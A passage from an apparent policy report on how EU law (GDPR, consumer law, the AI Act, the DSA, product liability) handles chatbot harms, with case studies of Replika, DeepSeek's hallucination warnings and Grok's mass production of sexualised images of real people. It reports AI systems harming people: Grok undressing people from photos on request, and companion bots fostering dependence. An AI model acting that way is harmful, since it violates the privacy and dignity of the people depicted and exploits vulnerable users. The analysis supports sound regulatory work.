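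The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability fits the boy's situation quite well. The harm can accumulate over time, according to a recital, and the authority need not show that the company intended it. But, as with the fasting plan, the authority would still have to prove distorted behaviour and likely significant harm. Loneliness isn't on the Act's list of vulnerabilities, so a case involving a lonely 40-year-old would have to rely on the separate ban on manipulative techniques. Because the maker rents its model, the case would normally go to a national authority, if the country has set one up.

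A GDPR case needs much less proof. The data protection authority can read the privacy notice and try to sign up as a child. If the company has no legal basis for using the data or no proper age check, the authority can order it to stop, whether or not anyone became dependent on the chatbot. Since the company has no EU office, every national authority can act without waiting for the Irish authority.

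The DSA's systemic-risk duties don't apply to such a small service. Article 25 of the DSA bans manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article also excludes practices already covered by consumer law or the GDPR, both of which apply to the boy's app.

| Law | What someone must prove | Likely evidence | How soon it could stop the harm |
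|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No legal basis, unclear information or poor age checks | The privacy notice and a test of the sign-up page | Days or weeks, with a temporary ban |
| Consumer law | A misleading claim, or pressure that affects a decision to pay or stay | Advertisements, design records and internal experiments | Weeks with an urgent order; otherwise months |
| AI Act | Exploitation of age, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Many conversations and probably expert evidence | Uncertain, but probably many months |
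| DSA | Inadequate measures against a systemic risk | Risk assessments, audits and user data | Never for this app; about two years for a very large service |
| Product liability | A defect, an injury and a link between them | Medical records and company documents | Compensation comes after the injury |

The breach that is easiest to prove is the one least related to the boy's dependence on the chatbot. A GDPR order may protect him by keeping him off the app, but it doesn't set rules for how the company's chatbot should treat lonely people.

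### Italy's case against Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot from the San Francisco company Luka. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended it in February 2023, citing "specific risks to children", according to AI Apps' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million*.

The Garante took its final decision on 10 April 2025 and announced it on 19 May. It fined Luka €5 million and, according to the EDPB's notice, ordered the company to comply with the GDPR. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* lists failures in age checks and in the legal basis for using people's data, including to develop the model. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model. Luka challenged the decision in court.

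The suspension came 26 months before the fine. If the Garante had needed to prove every breach first, Italian children could have used the app for another two years without that protection. The final decision also left some problems unresolved. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* reports that the Garante still saw persistent breaches and continuing risks to minors and vulnerable users.

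The case is good evidence that existing law can serve as a fallback, because in February 2023 the AI Act did not exist and the DSA did not yet apply to services like Replika. But the protection is indirect, since a Replika with a valid legal basis, a clear privacy notice and a reliable age check could satisfy the GDPR and still encourage adults to depend on it.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

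In June 2025, Italy's consumer authority, the AGCM, opened a consumer law case against DeepSeek over what it told users about "hallucinations", the false information that chatbots invent. Data protection authorities were investigating the company's use of personal data at the time.

DeepSeek's chat window carried only the words "AI-generated, for reference only", according to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence*. According to *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025) by AGCOM, Italy's communications authority, the AGCM objected that nothing there warned users that answers might be inaccurate, misleading or invented. The missing warning would be a misleading omission if it affected a transactional decision. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* explains that the AGCM treated choosing one chatbot over its competitors as such a decision.

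The AGCM never had to prove this, because DeepSeek offered commitments. The authority made them binding on 16 December 2025, six months after it opened the case, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. Similar cases against the French company Mistral and the Turkish maker of Nova AI also ended in commitments. Reuters reported on 30 April 2026 that all three companies had agreed to permanent warnings in their chatbots, and that DeepSeek would also invest in technology to reduce the problem. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* adds that the companies had 120 days to comply or risk fines.

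Six months is fast for digital enforcement, especially against a company with no EU establishment. But the AGCM mainly obtained warnings, and only for users in Italy. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) notes that the AGCM imposed no fines and found no infringement, so the cases don't settle what the law requires of other chatbots.

A warning also does little for the people whom false answers harm most. A student who sees one may check a date, but a teacher whom a chatbot falsely accuses of assault benefits only if the person reading the accusation takes the warning seriously.

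### When a chatbot counts as a defective product

A warning carries less weight in product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, states in a recital that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. To hold the maker liable, the injured person does not have to prove that it was careless, but must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

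**Software.** The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free apps count if a company supplies them commercially. The directive does not treat information as a product, which could matter a lot for chatbots. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that a fasting plan written by its chatbot is also information.

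The defect probably lies in the software that produced the plan. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same column for everyone, a chatbot generates advice for a particular user, who may have told it that she is 14. Under another recital, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. But the recitals don't mention chatbot answers, so a court will have to decide whether to treat them as information or as part of the software.

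A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including how children behave, so the maker of a companion app can't rely on terms of use that ban teenagers if it knows teenagers use the app anyway.

**Damage.** The directive covers death, physical injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It also covers psychological harm if a doctor certifies it and it affects the person's general health. The boy could claim for diagnosed depression but not for lost friendships. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability under the directive.

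The rules on evidence may be the most useful part of the law for someone suing an AI company. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile documents that don't yet exist. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. In the boy's case, the evidence could include records of the goodbye experiments. If the company refuses to disclose them, the court must presume that the product was defective.

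The court must also presume a defect if the company broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its role in the injury, was likely, so the boy's lawyers don't have to explain how the model works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Here overlap gives people more protection. A regulator's finding that a company broke a safety rule can help victims win compensation, and documents disclosed in court may give the regulator evidence for its own case.

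The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but updates will soon bring older chatbots under them too. If an update substantially changes software, for example by changing its risks, the law treats the updated software as a new product from the date of the update. Replacing the model behind a chatbot could well count as such a change.

Countries also have to write the directive into national law by the same date. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, private claimants there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a company.

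### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves out

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU rules. The directive would have covered claims under national fault rules, which require victims to prove that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault caused the AI's output.

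Without it, the same national rules still apply, but victims get no special help with evidence. This matters most for losses that product liability doesn't cover:

- Someone loses their savings after following a chatbot's financial advice.
- An AI system treats an applicant worse because of her ethnicity.
- A model damages a company's business, as in the Hugging Face break-in, since product liability compensates only natural persons.
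- A model causes harm during testing, before its developer has put it on the market or into service.

Some of these victims have other legal options. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for unlawful use of their data, which could help the falsely accused teacher. National discrimination law may help the applicant.

The break-in has revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies' experiments go wrong. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in an October debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU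 a full rulebook.

Kokalari's reply doesn't address part of the problem, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation. But reviving the old proposal would help less than its supporters suggest, because its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and most general-purpose chatbots aren't high-risk.

### How much of the gap fallback law closes

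Fallback law narrows the gap for small chatbots. The DSA's systemic-risk duties do not apply to the boy's app, but a data protection authority could block it, a consumer authority could ban its sales tactics, and a court could award him compensation. The app creates a safety gap only if none of these bodies can act in time.

That happens more easily under fallback law, because nobody has to check the chatbot for emotional harm before launch. In theory, the threat of lawsuits makes companies check anyway, but how well this works depends on how many victims sue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app injures 100 teenagers a year at €50,000 each, and that a redesign costing €2 million a year would prevent every injury. The injuries cost €5 million a year, so the redesign is worthwhile for society. But if only 5% of the victims sue and win, the company pays €250,000 a year and saves money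 by leaving the app unchanged. The redesign pays for itself only once 40% of them win. Representative actions could raise that share, since a family doesn't have to find a lawyer and take on an AI company alone.

Consumer authorities also vary in how actively they enforce the law. Italy's has brought three cases on chatbot warnings, but authorities in other countries may not do the same. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* summarises the Commission's view that insufficient enforcement and legal uncertainty undermine consumer protection. However, a briefing by the law firm A&L Goodbody, also titled *Digital Fairness Act*, reports yearly increases in cross-border consumer investigations and more class actions across the EU.

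People who never used the chatbot get uneven protection. If a chatbot encourages a user to attack someone, the victim can claim under product liability law, although linking the attack to a defect would be difficult. The falsely accused teacher isn't the chatbot company's customer and has suffered no injury that product liability covers, so the GDPR remains the main basis for a claim. Damage to an election may leave no individual with a claim. And if a model helped someone start a pandemic, its developer would run out of money long before compensating the victims. Fallback law is therefore a reasonable backup for harm to individual users, but a poor substitute for the AI Act's duties on the most capable models.

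### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

The Commission has now proposed two laws that address companion chatbots more directly. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

It proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh explains that Article 14 would cover companions and general chatbots that minors can access, whatever their size. Providers would have to assess risks before launch and avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception matters because a chatbot can't respond properly to a minor who mentioned suicide the night before if it has no access to that conversation.

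These rules would protect the boy earlier than any existing law, because the company would have to look for the problem before he downloaded the app. They would still be hard to apply. Nobody has a clear test for when comfort becomes dependence, and Article 14 doesn't expressly address models that become warm and agreeable through training. Micro and small companies would not have to keep monitoring the risk after launch, although dependence may appear only after months of use.

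The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every country, and would:

- ban manipulative interfaces for all traders, not only online platforms;
- blacklist ten deceptive design practices, such as repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision;
- let users switch off addictive features, including certain AI interactions;
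- let the Commission enforce the rules in EU-wide cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would no longer have to prove that a practice distorted anyone's decisions. That would make a case like the boy's much easier. The proposal also expands the definition of vulnerability to include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgement. This might cover a divorce but not ordinary loneliness.

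Switching off addictive features is the weakest part, because the boy would have to disable the thing he depends on, probably while it was asking him not to go. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the Commission for rejecting an option to turn such features off by default, partly on the grounds that it might disrupt business models.

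Industry makes the opposite complaint, that the proposal duplicates existing rules. Peters (2026) argues this in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a statement from the technology lobby group CCIA. Apple, Google and TikTok had already told the Commission that existing law addresses these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right, since the 2005 directive can already cover much of this conduct. But Domínguez de Olazábal observes that deceptive designs have spread anyway, because authorities need complex assessments to prove unfairness. A clearer ban on the same conduct could therefore improve protection even if it adds to the overlap.

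Neither proposal is law. Parliament and the member states had not taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. In 2025, Goodwin thought it could enter into force by late 2027, in which case its rules would start to apply in late 2028.

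## Several authorities investigating the same conduct

The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act would let even more authorities act against the same chatbot. One recent case, in which several authorities have already acted, shows what an extra authority adds.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began undressing strangers with its chatbot, Grok, by giving it a person's photo and an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture. Within weeks, the European Commission, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, French prosecutors and two British regulators began investigating. If overlap works as insurance, at least one of them should have stopped harm that the others couldn't. Otherwise, the overlap only duplicates work, and X has had to answer similar questions several times without anyone being safer.

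### Where the figure of 23,000 children comes from

The best-known estimate of the harm, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), is that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. Researchers also used AI to pick out possible images of children, then checked by hand that each person was clearly under 18. They found 101 such images, about 0.5% of the sample, and applied that rate to all 4.6 million to get roughly 23,000.

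The estimate is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The method probably also missed some teenagers who looked like adults.

Not all of these images are child sexual abuse material in the legal sense. The group counted images of people in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear. It did not see the users' prompts, so it couldn't tell how many people had consented or which original photos were already sexualised. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That overstates the source, which gives a central estimate for a broader category.

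Other counts support the overall scale. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people who looked 18 or younger. The 2% isn't comparable with the 0.5% figure because it includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexualised.

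### When X restricted Grok, and why

The main events ran as follows:

- **29 December 2025:** Use of Grok's new one-click image editing takes off.
- **5 January 2026:** Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacts X.
- **9 January:** X limits the feature to paying users.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opens a formal investigation.
- **14 January:** X and its sister company xAI, which makes Grok, add technical limits on undressing real people.
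- **26 January:** The Commission opens a case under the DSA.
- **3 February:** The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opens investigations into X and xAI. French investigators search X's Paris offices the same day.
- **17 February:** Ireland's Data Protection Commission announces a GDPR inquiry.
- **2 December:** The AI Act's ban on such tools starts to apply.

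X introduced both restrictions before the Commission or the Irish authority opened a formal case, so neither case can have caused them. Informal pressure may have contributed to them. IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026) reproduces a statement that Irish officials had been in contact with X since the first media reports.

*UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that the January restrictions followed concerns among regulators around the world. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* (The Decoder) links them to investigations in the UK, India, Malaysia and the United States. Malaysia and Indonesia went further and blocked Grok completely, according to *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes* (Kapoor, 2026).

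It is impossible to tell which of these mattered most, but much of the pressure came from different countries rather than from several laws in one place. With only one digital law in the EU, Malaysia could still have blocked Grok and Ofcom could still have opened its case. The episode is therefore good evidence for having several governments able to act, but weaker evidence for having several regimes inside the EU.

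Speed mattered because Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day, by the campaign group's estimate. At that pace, it would have produced over 3 million more if X had left the feature fully open for another 12 days, until the Commission opened its case.

The restrictions were also incomplete. According to Futurism (2026), X promised to "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such images are illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X on 15 January.

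Problems continued for months:

- In June, researchers could still make fake nudes with Grok, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*.
- The same month, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the images had broken Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough, as Karadeglija (2026), in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, reported.
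- In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, said that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Reports of a Canadian child protection group's September findings disagree about Grok. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, says Grok was still generating banned material, while PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk* says X had reined Grok in but could not stop users from posting abuse material.

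### What each authority could do

| Authority and law | What it is examining | Strongest powers | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, DSA | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Interim measures; fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Opened a case |
| Irish Data Protection Commission, GDPR | Whether X used people's data lawfully, designed the feature to protect them and assessed its impact | Ban on the use of data; fines up to 4% | Opened an inquiry |
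| Paris prosecutors, criminal law | Possible crimes by the company or its managers | Searches; prosecution | Searched X's offices |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Whether X protected UK users from illegal content | Fines up to 10% of worldwide revenue; a court order to block the site | Tested X, obtained one change and narrowed its case |
| ICO, UK data protection law | How X and xAI used people's data to develop and run Grok | Order to stop; fines up to 4% | Opened two investigations |
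| AI Office, AI Act | Nothing yet under the new ban, which does not cover earlier conduct | Withdrawal from the market; fines up to 7% | No case over these images |

By early December 2026, none of the European cases had produced a published final decision.

The British cases are the best example of one law covering what another misses. Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if its users can interact with one another, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. Even then, the Act does not regulate everything the chatbot produces.

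Data protection law has no such categories. If a man uses the standalone app to make a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone, Ofcom's rules on illegal content would not apply, but the ICO could examine whether xAI was allowed to process the colleague's photo. ICO (2026) said its investigations cover both X and xAI, and the law firm Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* (2026) calls the data protection route arguably the more straightforward one.

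Neither of the EU's two cases covers Grok's standalone app. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns Grok's features inside X, and the Irish inquiry concerns the Grok account on X. The GDPR does apply to the standalone app, and a data protection authority could open another case.

On X, either authority could have acted to stop the practice. The Irish authority could have banned the use of people's photos or gone to court, as it did in 2024, when X promised to suspend training on some European posts. The Commission could have ordered interim measures. Neither announced such a step, perhaps because X had already restricted the feature and the case looked less urgent.

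Ofcom has more trouble acting quickly. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) says Ofcom needs about as much evidence for an interim court order as for a full one. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, suggests a lower threshold and a new power to require urgent action without going to court first.

Ofcom collected its own evidence. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists an audit in February and March 2026, for which staff planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that users who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography on X, and that X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fix made children safer, but the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside its questions about children's access to harmful content,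 without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

Unlike the regulators, the prosecutors in the French inquiry can pursue individuals. According to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle links to, they suspect Elon Musk, X's owner, of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. A civil claim can also provide compensation for victims. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a High Court case in which the British MP Jess Asato is testing whether xAI is liable for sexualised images that its users generate.

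### X's risk reports left out Grok

These investigations all began after people had been harmed. The DSA's risk assessments and the GDPR's impact assessments should identify dangers before people are harmed. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has also required an assessment of the risks from illegal content.

Vergnolle read X's three yearly risk reports under the DSA and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its own controls adequate. That report's discussion of minors dealt mostly with age checks and access to the platform, not with what someone might do to a child's photo.

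Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or one of its "related systems", which the DSA's risk assessment must cover. X could argue that Grok belongs to xAI and is a separate service. The case for including Grok is strongest for its account on X, which replies to X's users in public and posts its images there, and less obvious for the standalone app. The Commission's decision on this point could also help settle how much of ChatGPT's ordinary chat the DSA covers.

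xAI had reason to expect trouble. It had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images in August 2025 (TechSpot, 2026), and Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year.

Three laws therefore called for an advance check of some kind, and Grok still flooded X with these images. X had to do each check itself, which is the common-mode problem that Sagan described. No authority has yet established whether X broke any of these duties, but an outside test of the editing feature before launch would probably have protected people more than a fourth report by X.

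### What the new ban adds

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act partly because of the Grok images. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026), the new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, almost a year after the images spread.

If the ban had applied in early January, an authority could easily have shown that users could foreseeably and repeatedly get sexualised images from Grok, since a short instruction was enough. It would still have had to show that X's safeguards were inadequate and that the ban covered these images.

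Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, described an "outright ban on AI nudification apps", as quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. But recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation limits the ban on images of adults to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the 3 million images in the campaign group's estimate showed people in bikinis or underwear, so the ban would not cover all of them. The ban on images of children uses the definition of abuse material in EU criminal law, which might not cover every image of a child in a bikini.

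The GDPR can cover these images because it applies to any identifiable person's photo, whatever the altered picture shows. The ban applies to the standalone Grok app and to small "nudify" apps that the DSA's risk duties don't reach. Together, the two laws protect people whom either one alone might leave unprotected.

The ban adds less for X, which already had a duty under the DSA to assess and reduce these risks. Vergnolle asks whether Europe should have enforced that duty instead of writing a new rule. Europe probably needed both, since faster DSA enforcement wouldn't have helped someone whose classmate used a nudify app with 50,000 users. As with ChatGPT, the Commission enforces both laws against Grok on X, so the ban adds little protection if the Commission is reluctant to act.

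### When two penalties for the same conduct are lawful

Overlap could also lead to two fines. The principle of *ne bis in idem*, that nobody is tried or punished twice for the same conduct, limits when this is lawful. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies it to criminal penalties, and the Court of Justice also treats administrative fines as criminal if they are severe and meant to punish. Large fines under the DSA and the GDPR would very likely meet both conditions.

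For Article 50 to apply, three things must be true:

1. Both cases are against the same person or company.
2. Both concern the same facts, meaning events that are inseparably linked in time and place. It doesn't matter if the two laws give the offence different names.
3. One case has ended in a final decision on the merits, which can be an acquittal.

Even then, a second penalty may be lawful. The Court of Justice set out the conditions in *bpost* (C-117/20), decided in March 2022. In 2011, Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts. In 2012, the competition authority fined it €37.4 million over the same discounts, treating them as an abuse of market power. A court later annulled the first fine because the discounts were not discriminatory, and bpost argued that this final judgment barred the second fine.

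The Court held that EU law could allow both cases, and left the Belgian court to check the conditions. They would apply to a DSA fine and a GDPR fine on X as follows:

| Condition | Would X's case meet it? |
|---|---|
| The law provides for both penalties | Yes. Each law has its own fines, and neither excludes the other |
| The two laws have different legitimate aims | Probably. The DSA addresses harm to society from very large services, and the GDPR protects people whose data a company uses |
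| Clear rules let the company foresee two cases and coordination between the authorities | Partly. X could foresee two cases, but the rules on coordination are thin |
| The authorities coordinate and act close together in time | Possibly. They opened their cases three weeks apart |
| The penalties together match the seriousness of the offence | Yes, if the second authority takes the first fine into account |

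*Nordzucker* (C-151/20), decided the same day, shows when the second condition fails. Germany's competition authority had already fined a sugar producer for a cartel, and Austria's authority wanted to take action against the producer over the same cartel. The Court held that both authorities were enforcing the same ban for the same purpose, so a second penalty for the same conduct could not be justified. Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not already punished the cartel's effects in Austria. By the same reasoning, two data protection authorities could not both fine X under the GDPR for the same harm to the same people.

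X's lawyers could argue that the DSA and the GDPR have the same aim here, since both protect fundamental rights. That argument would be strongest if the Commission fined X for adding Grok's editing feature without a risk assessment and the Irish regulator then fined it for doing so without an impact assessment. It would be weaker if the Irish regulator fined X for using women's photos without a legal basis, because that fine would concern what happened to each woman and not only X's failure to plan.

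Timing is less of a problem. At the median pace of DSA cases, the Commission would decide in November 2027. If the Irish inquiry takes as long as the WhatsApp case did, it will end 11 months later, in October 2028. That gap is shorter than the one in *bpost*, where the two fines were about 17 months apart. Because a fine is not final while X can still appeal, both authorities could fine X before Article 50 applied, and the courts would have to decide whether both fines could stand.

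Suppose (with invented numbers) that X's worldwide turnover is €3 billion. The maximum fines would be €180 million under the DSA and €120 million under the GDPR. If the Commission had already fined X €100 million, and the Irish authority thought the whole episode deserved €130 million in total, the Irish authority should add about €30 million rather than the full €130 million.

Some penalties don't raise this problem. X's €120 million DSA fine of December 2025 concerned transparency, so the facts are different. British fines don't count because Article 50 covers only decisions made within the EU. Convicting one of X's managers in France wouldn't prevent an EU fine on the company, which is a different person in law. But if France convicted the company itself, a later EU fine for the same facts would have to pass the *bpost* test. The AI Act's new bans don't rule out criminal prosecution, but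 under recital 15 of the amending regulation, member states should respect *ne bis in idem* when punishing the same conduct under both the Act and criminal law.

*Ne bis in idem* restricts punishment, and an order that only requires X to change Grok is not a punishment. One authority's fine should therefore not prevent another from ordering changes that make Grok safer for users.

### The duty to consult

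An authority may also need to decide a question that normally belongs to another. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), the ruling that lets competition authorities consider the GDPR, the Court of Justice explained how they must do it. Germany's competition authority had banned Facebook in 2019 from combining people's data from different services without their consent. The Court said that an authority in this position must take these steps:

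1. Check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct.
2. If so, follow that ruling on the GDPR, but draw its own conclusions under competition law.
3. If the ruling's scope is unclear or a data protection authority is already investigating, consult that authority and find out whether to wait. The duty to consult also applies if nobody is investigating but the competition authority suspects a breach of the GDPR.
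4. Continue if the data protection authority raises no objection or does not answer within a reasonable time.

The fourth step matters most for safety because it prevents one authority from blocking another by staying silent. However, the Court did not say how long a reasonable time is.

The ruling concerned competition authorities, but the Court based it on sincere cooperation, which the EU treaties require of both EU bodies and national authorities. Under the EDPB's guidelines on the DSA, DSA enforcers and data protection authorities should therefore consult each other. In the Grok case, the Commission should ask the Irish authority before it concludes that X had no right to use the women's photos. It can decide for itself whether X assessed the risks that the DSA lists.

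Consultation could lead each authority to leave the hard questions to the other. That doesn't seem to have happened at the start of the Grok cases. The Irish authority opened its inquiry three weeks after the Commission opened its DSA case, although it could easily have used that case as a reason to wait.

### Evidence that authorities cannot freely share

Authorities may be free to discuss a case but not to exchange their files. As with ChatGPT, recital 32 of the amending regulation stops the AI Office from using information that X gave the Commission's DSA staff unless X agrees. Suppose that information includes internal tests from December 2026 showing that Grok still edits images to undress people on request. X might agree to avoid answering the same questions twice, but it has little reason to help build a case for a second fine.

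There are good reasons for such limits. A company that must hand over documents should know what they are for, and it may answer more openly if other authorities can't use its answers against it. An authority also shouldn't use one law's strong powers to collect evidence for a case it couldn't otherwise investigate.

The limits may not be absolute. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks (C-67/91), the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information supplied to the Commission for its competition cases as evidence in their own, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open a case. If the same reasoning applies to recital 32, the AI Office could use X's tests as a reason to investigate and then ask for its own evidence. This would delay the case but not prevent it.

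The rules on sharing information are less clear between data protection authorities and other regulators. In July 2026, EDPB (2026) asked the Commission to propose a legal basis for exchanging information relevant to enforcement, including confidential information. Its chair, Anu Talus, said that "practical challenges" had arisen in cooperation under the DSA and the DMA (Figueiredo, 2026). The board did not name a case that had failed for this reason, so its request shows that the rules hinder regulators but not how much harm this causes. The board also discussed lending staff to lead authorities and running more joint operations, which would help with a separate problem, the growing number of complaints.

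Evidence from outside the company avoids most of these restrictions. Any authority can use the published counts of Grok's images or test the chatbot itself, as Ofcom set out to do. But each authority needs X's documents to learn when the company's managers found out about the problem and which safeguards they rejected. Even the proposed clearinghouse for digital regulators would need a legal basis to pass confidential files between authorities.

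A clear basis for sharing would also make a second fine easier to defend. Under *bpost*, companies must be able to foresee that the authorities will coordinate. If the Commission and Ireland both fine X, X's lawyers could quote the EDPB's request as evidence that the rules for coordinating were missing.

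## Proposals to merge, rank or coordinate the laws

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) counts 171 EU digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies that govern, implement or enforce them. Some reformers want one strong supervisor. Others want fewer laws, or a clear order of priority between them, and others want existing authorities to work together better. Some people would mostly keep the current rules and enforce them.

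### The AI Office as sole supervisor

Since this year's amendments, Article 75 of the AI Act has made the AI Office the only body that can enforce the Act against two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group;
- systems that are very large online platforms or search engines under the DSA, or are built into one.

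National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when one company made both the system and the model. These are systems for critical infrastructure (such as the water supply) and courts, systems related to products with their own safety laws (such as toys), and some systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. These exceptions do not apply to systems inside designated services.

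Suppose the Dublin company from the first section sells access to its model, and a Spanish sports shop uses the model to build a fitness assistant for its website.

| Product or use | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The model | AI Office |
| The company's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A study assistant that the company's subsidiary builds on the model | AI Office |
| A talking toy that the company builds on the model | National authority |
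| The shop's fitness assistant | National authority |
| A school's use of the company's chatbot | National authority for the school, AI Office for the company |

Suppose the chatbot and the fitness assistant both keep giving teenagers fasting plans, and the pattern is serious enough to break the ban on exploiting children's vulnerability. The AI Office can order the company to fix its chatbot. The Spanish authority can order the shop to fix its assistant or take it down, but it has no power over the model. If the company fixes its chatbot by adding a filter, the fault remains in the shop's assistant and in those of other shops that use the model. Each national authority may have to discover the same fault separately.

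The AI Office could spare them that work by telling them what it found, or by making the company change the model. But it can demand a change to the model only under the model rules, which are poorly suited to dealing with harm to teenagers. Dividing responsibility between the AI Office and the national authorities could therefore leave a known fault uncorrected.

Central supervision still has important advantages. As with the DSA's extra duties, the company can't change its supervisor by moving its headquarters, and a single office can build expertise that 27 small ones can't. National enforcement is also very uneven. According to Zenner and Koomen, the German, Spanish and Italian data protection authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines in 2024, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Fines are a poor measure of protection, but company behaviour alone probably doesn't explain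 a difference that large.

To oversee these systems, the AI Office can also inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system and order the company to keep documents. If the company refuses to obey a decision, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

### What happens if the AI Office does nothing

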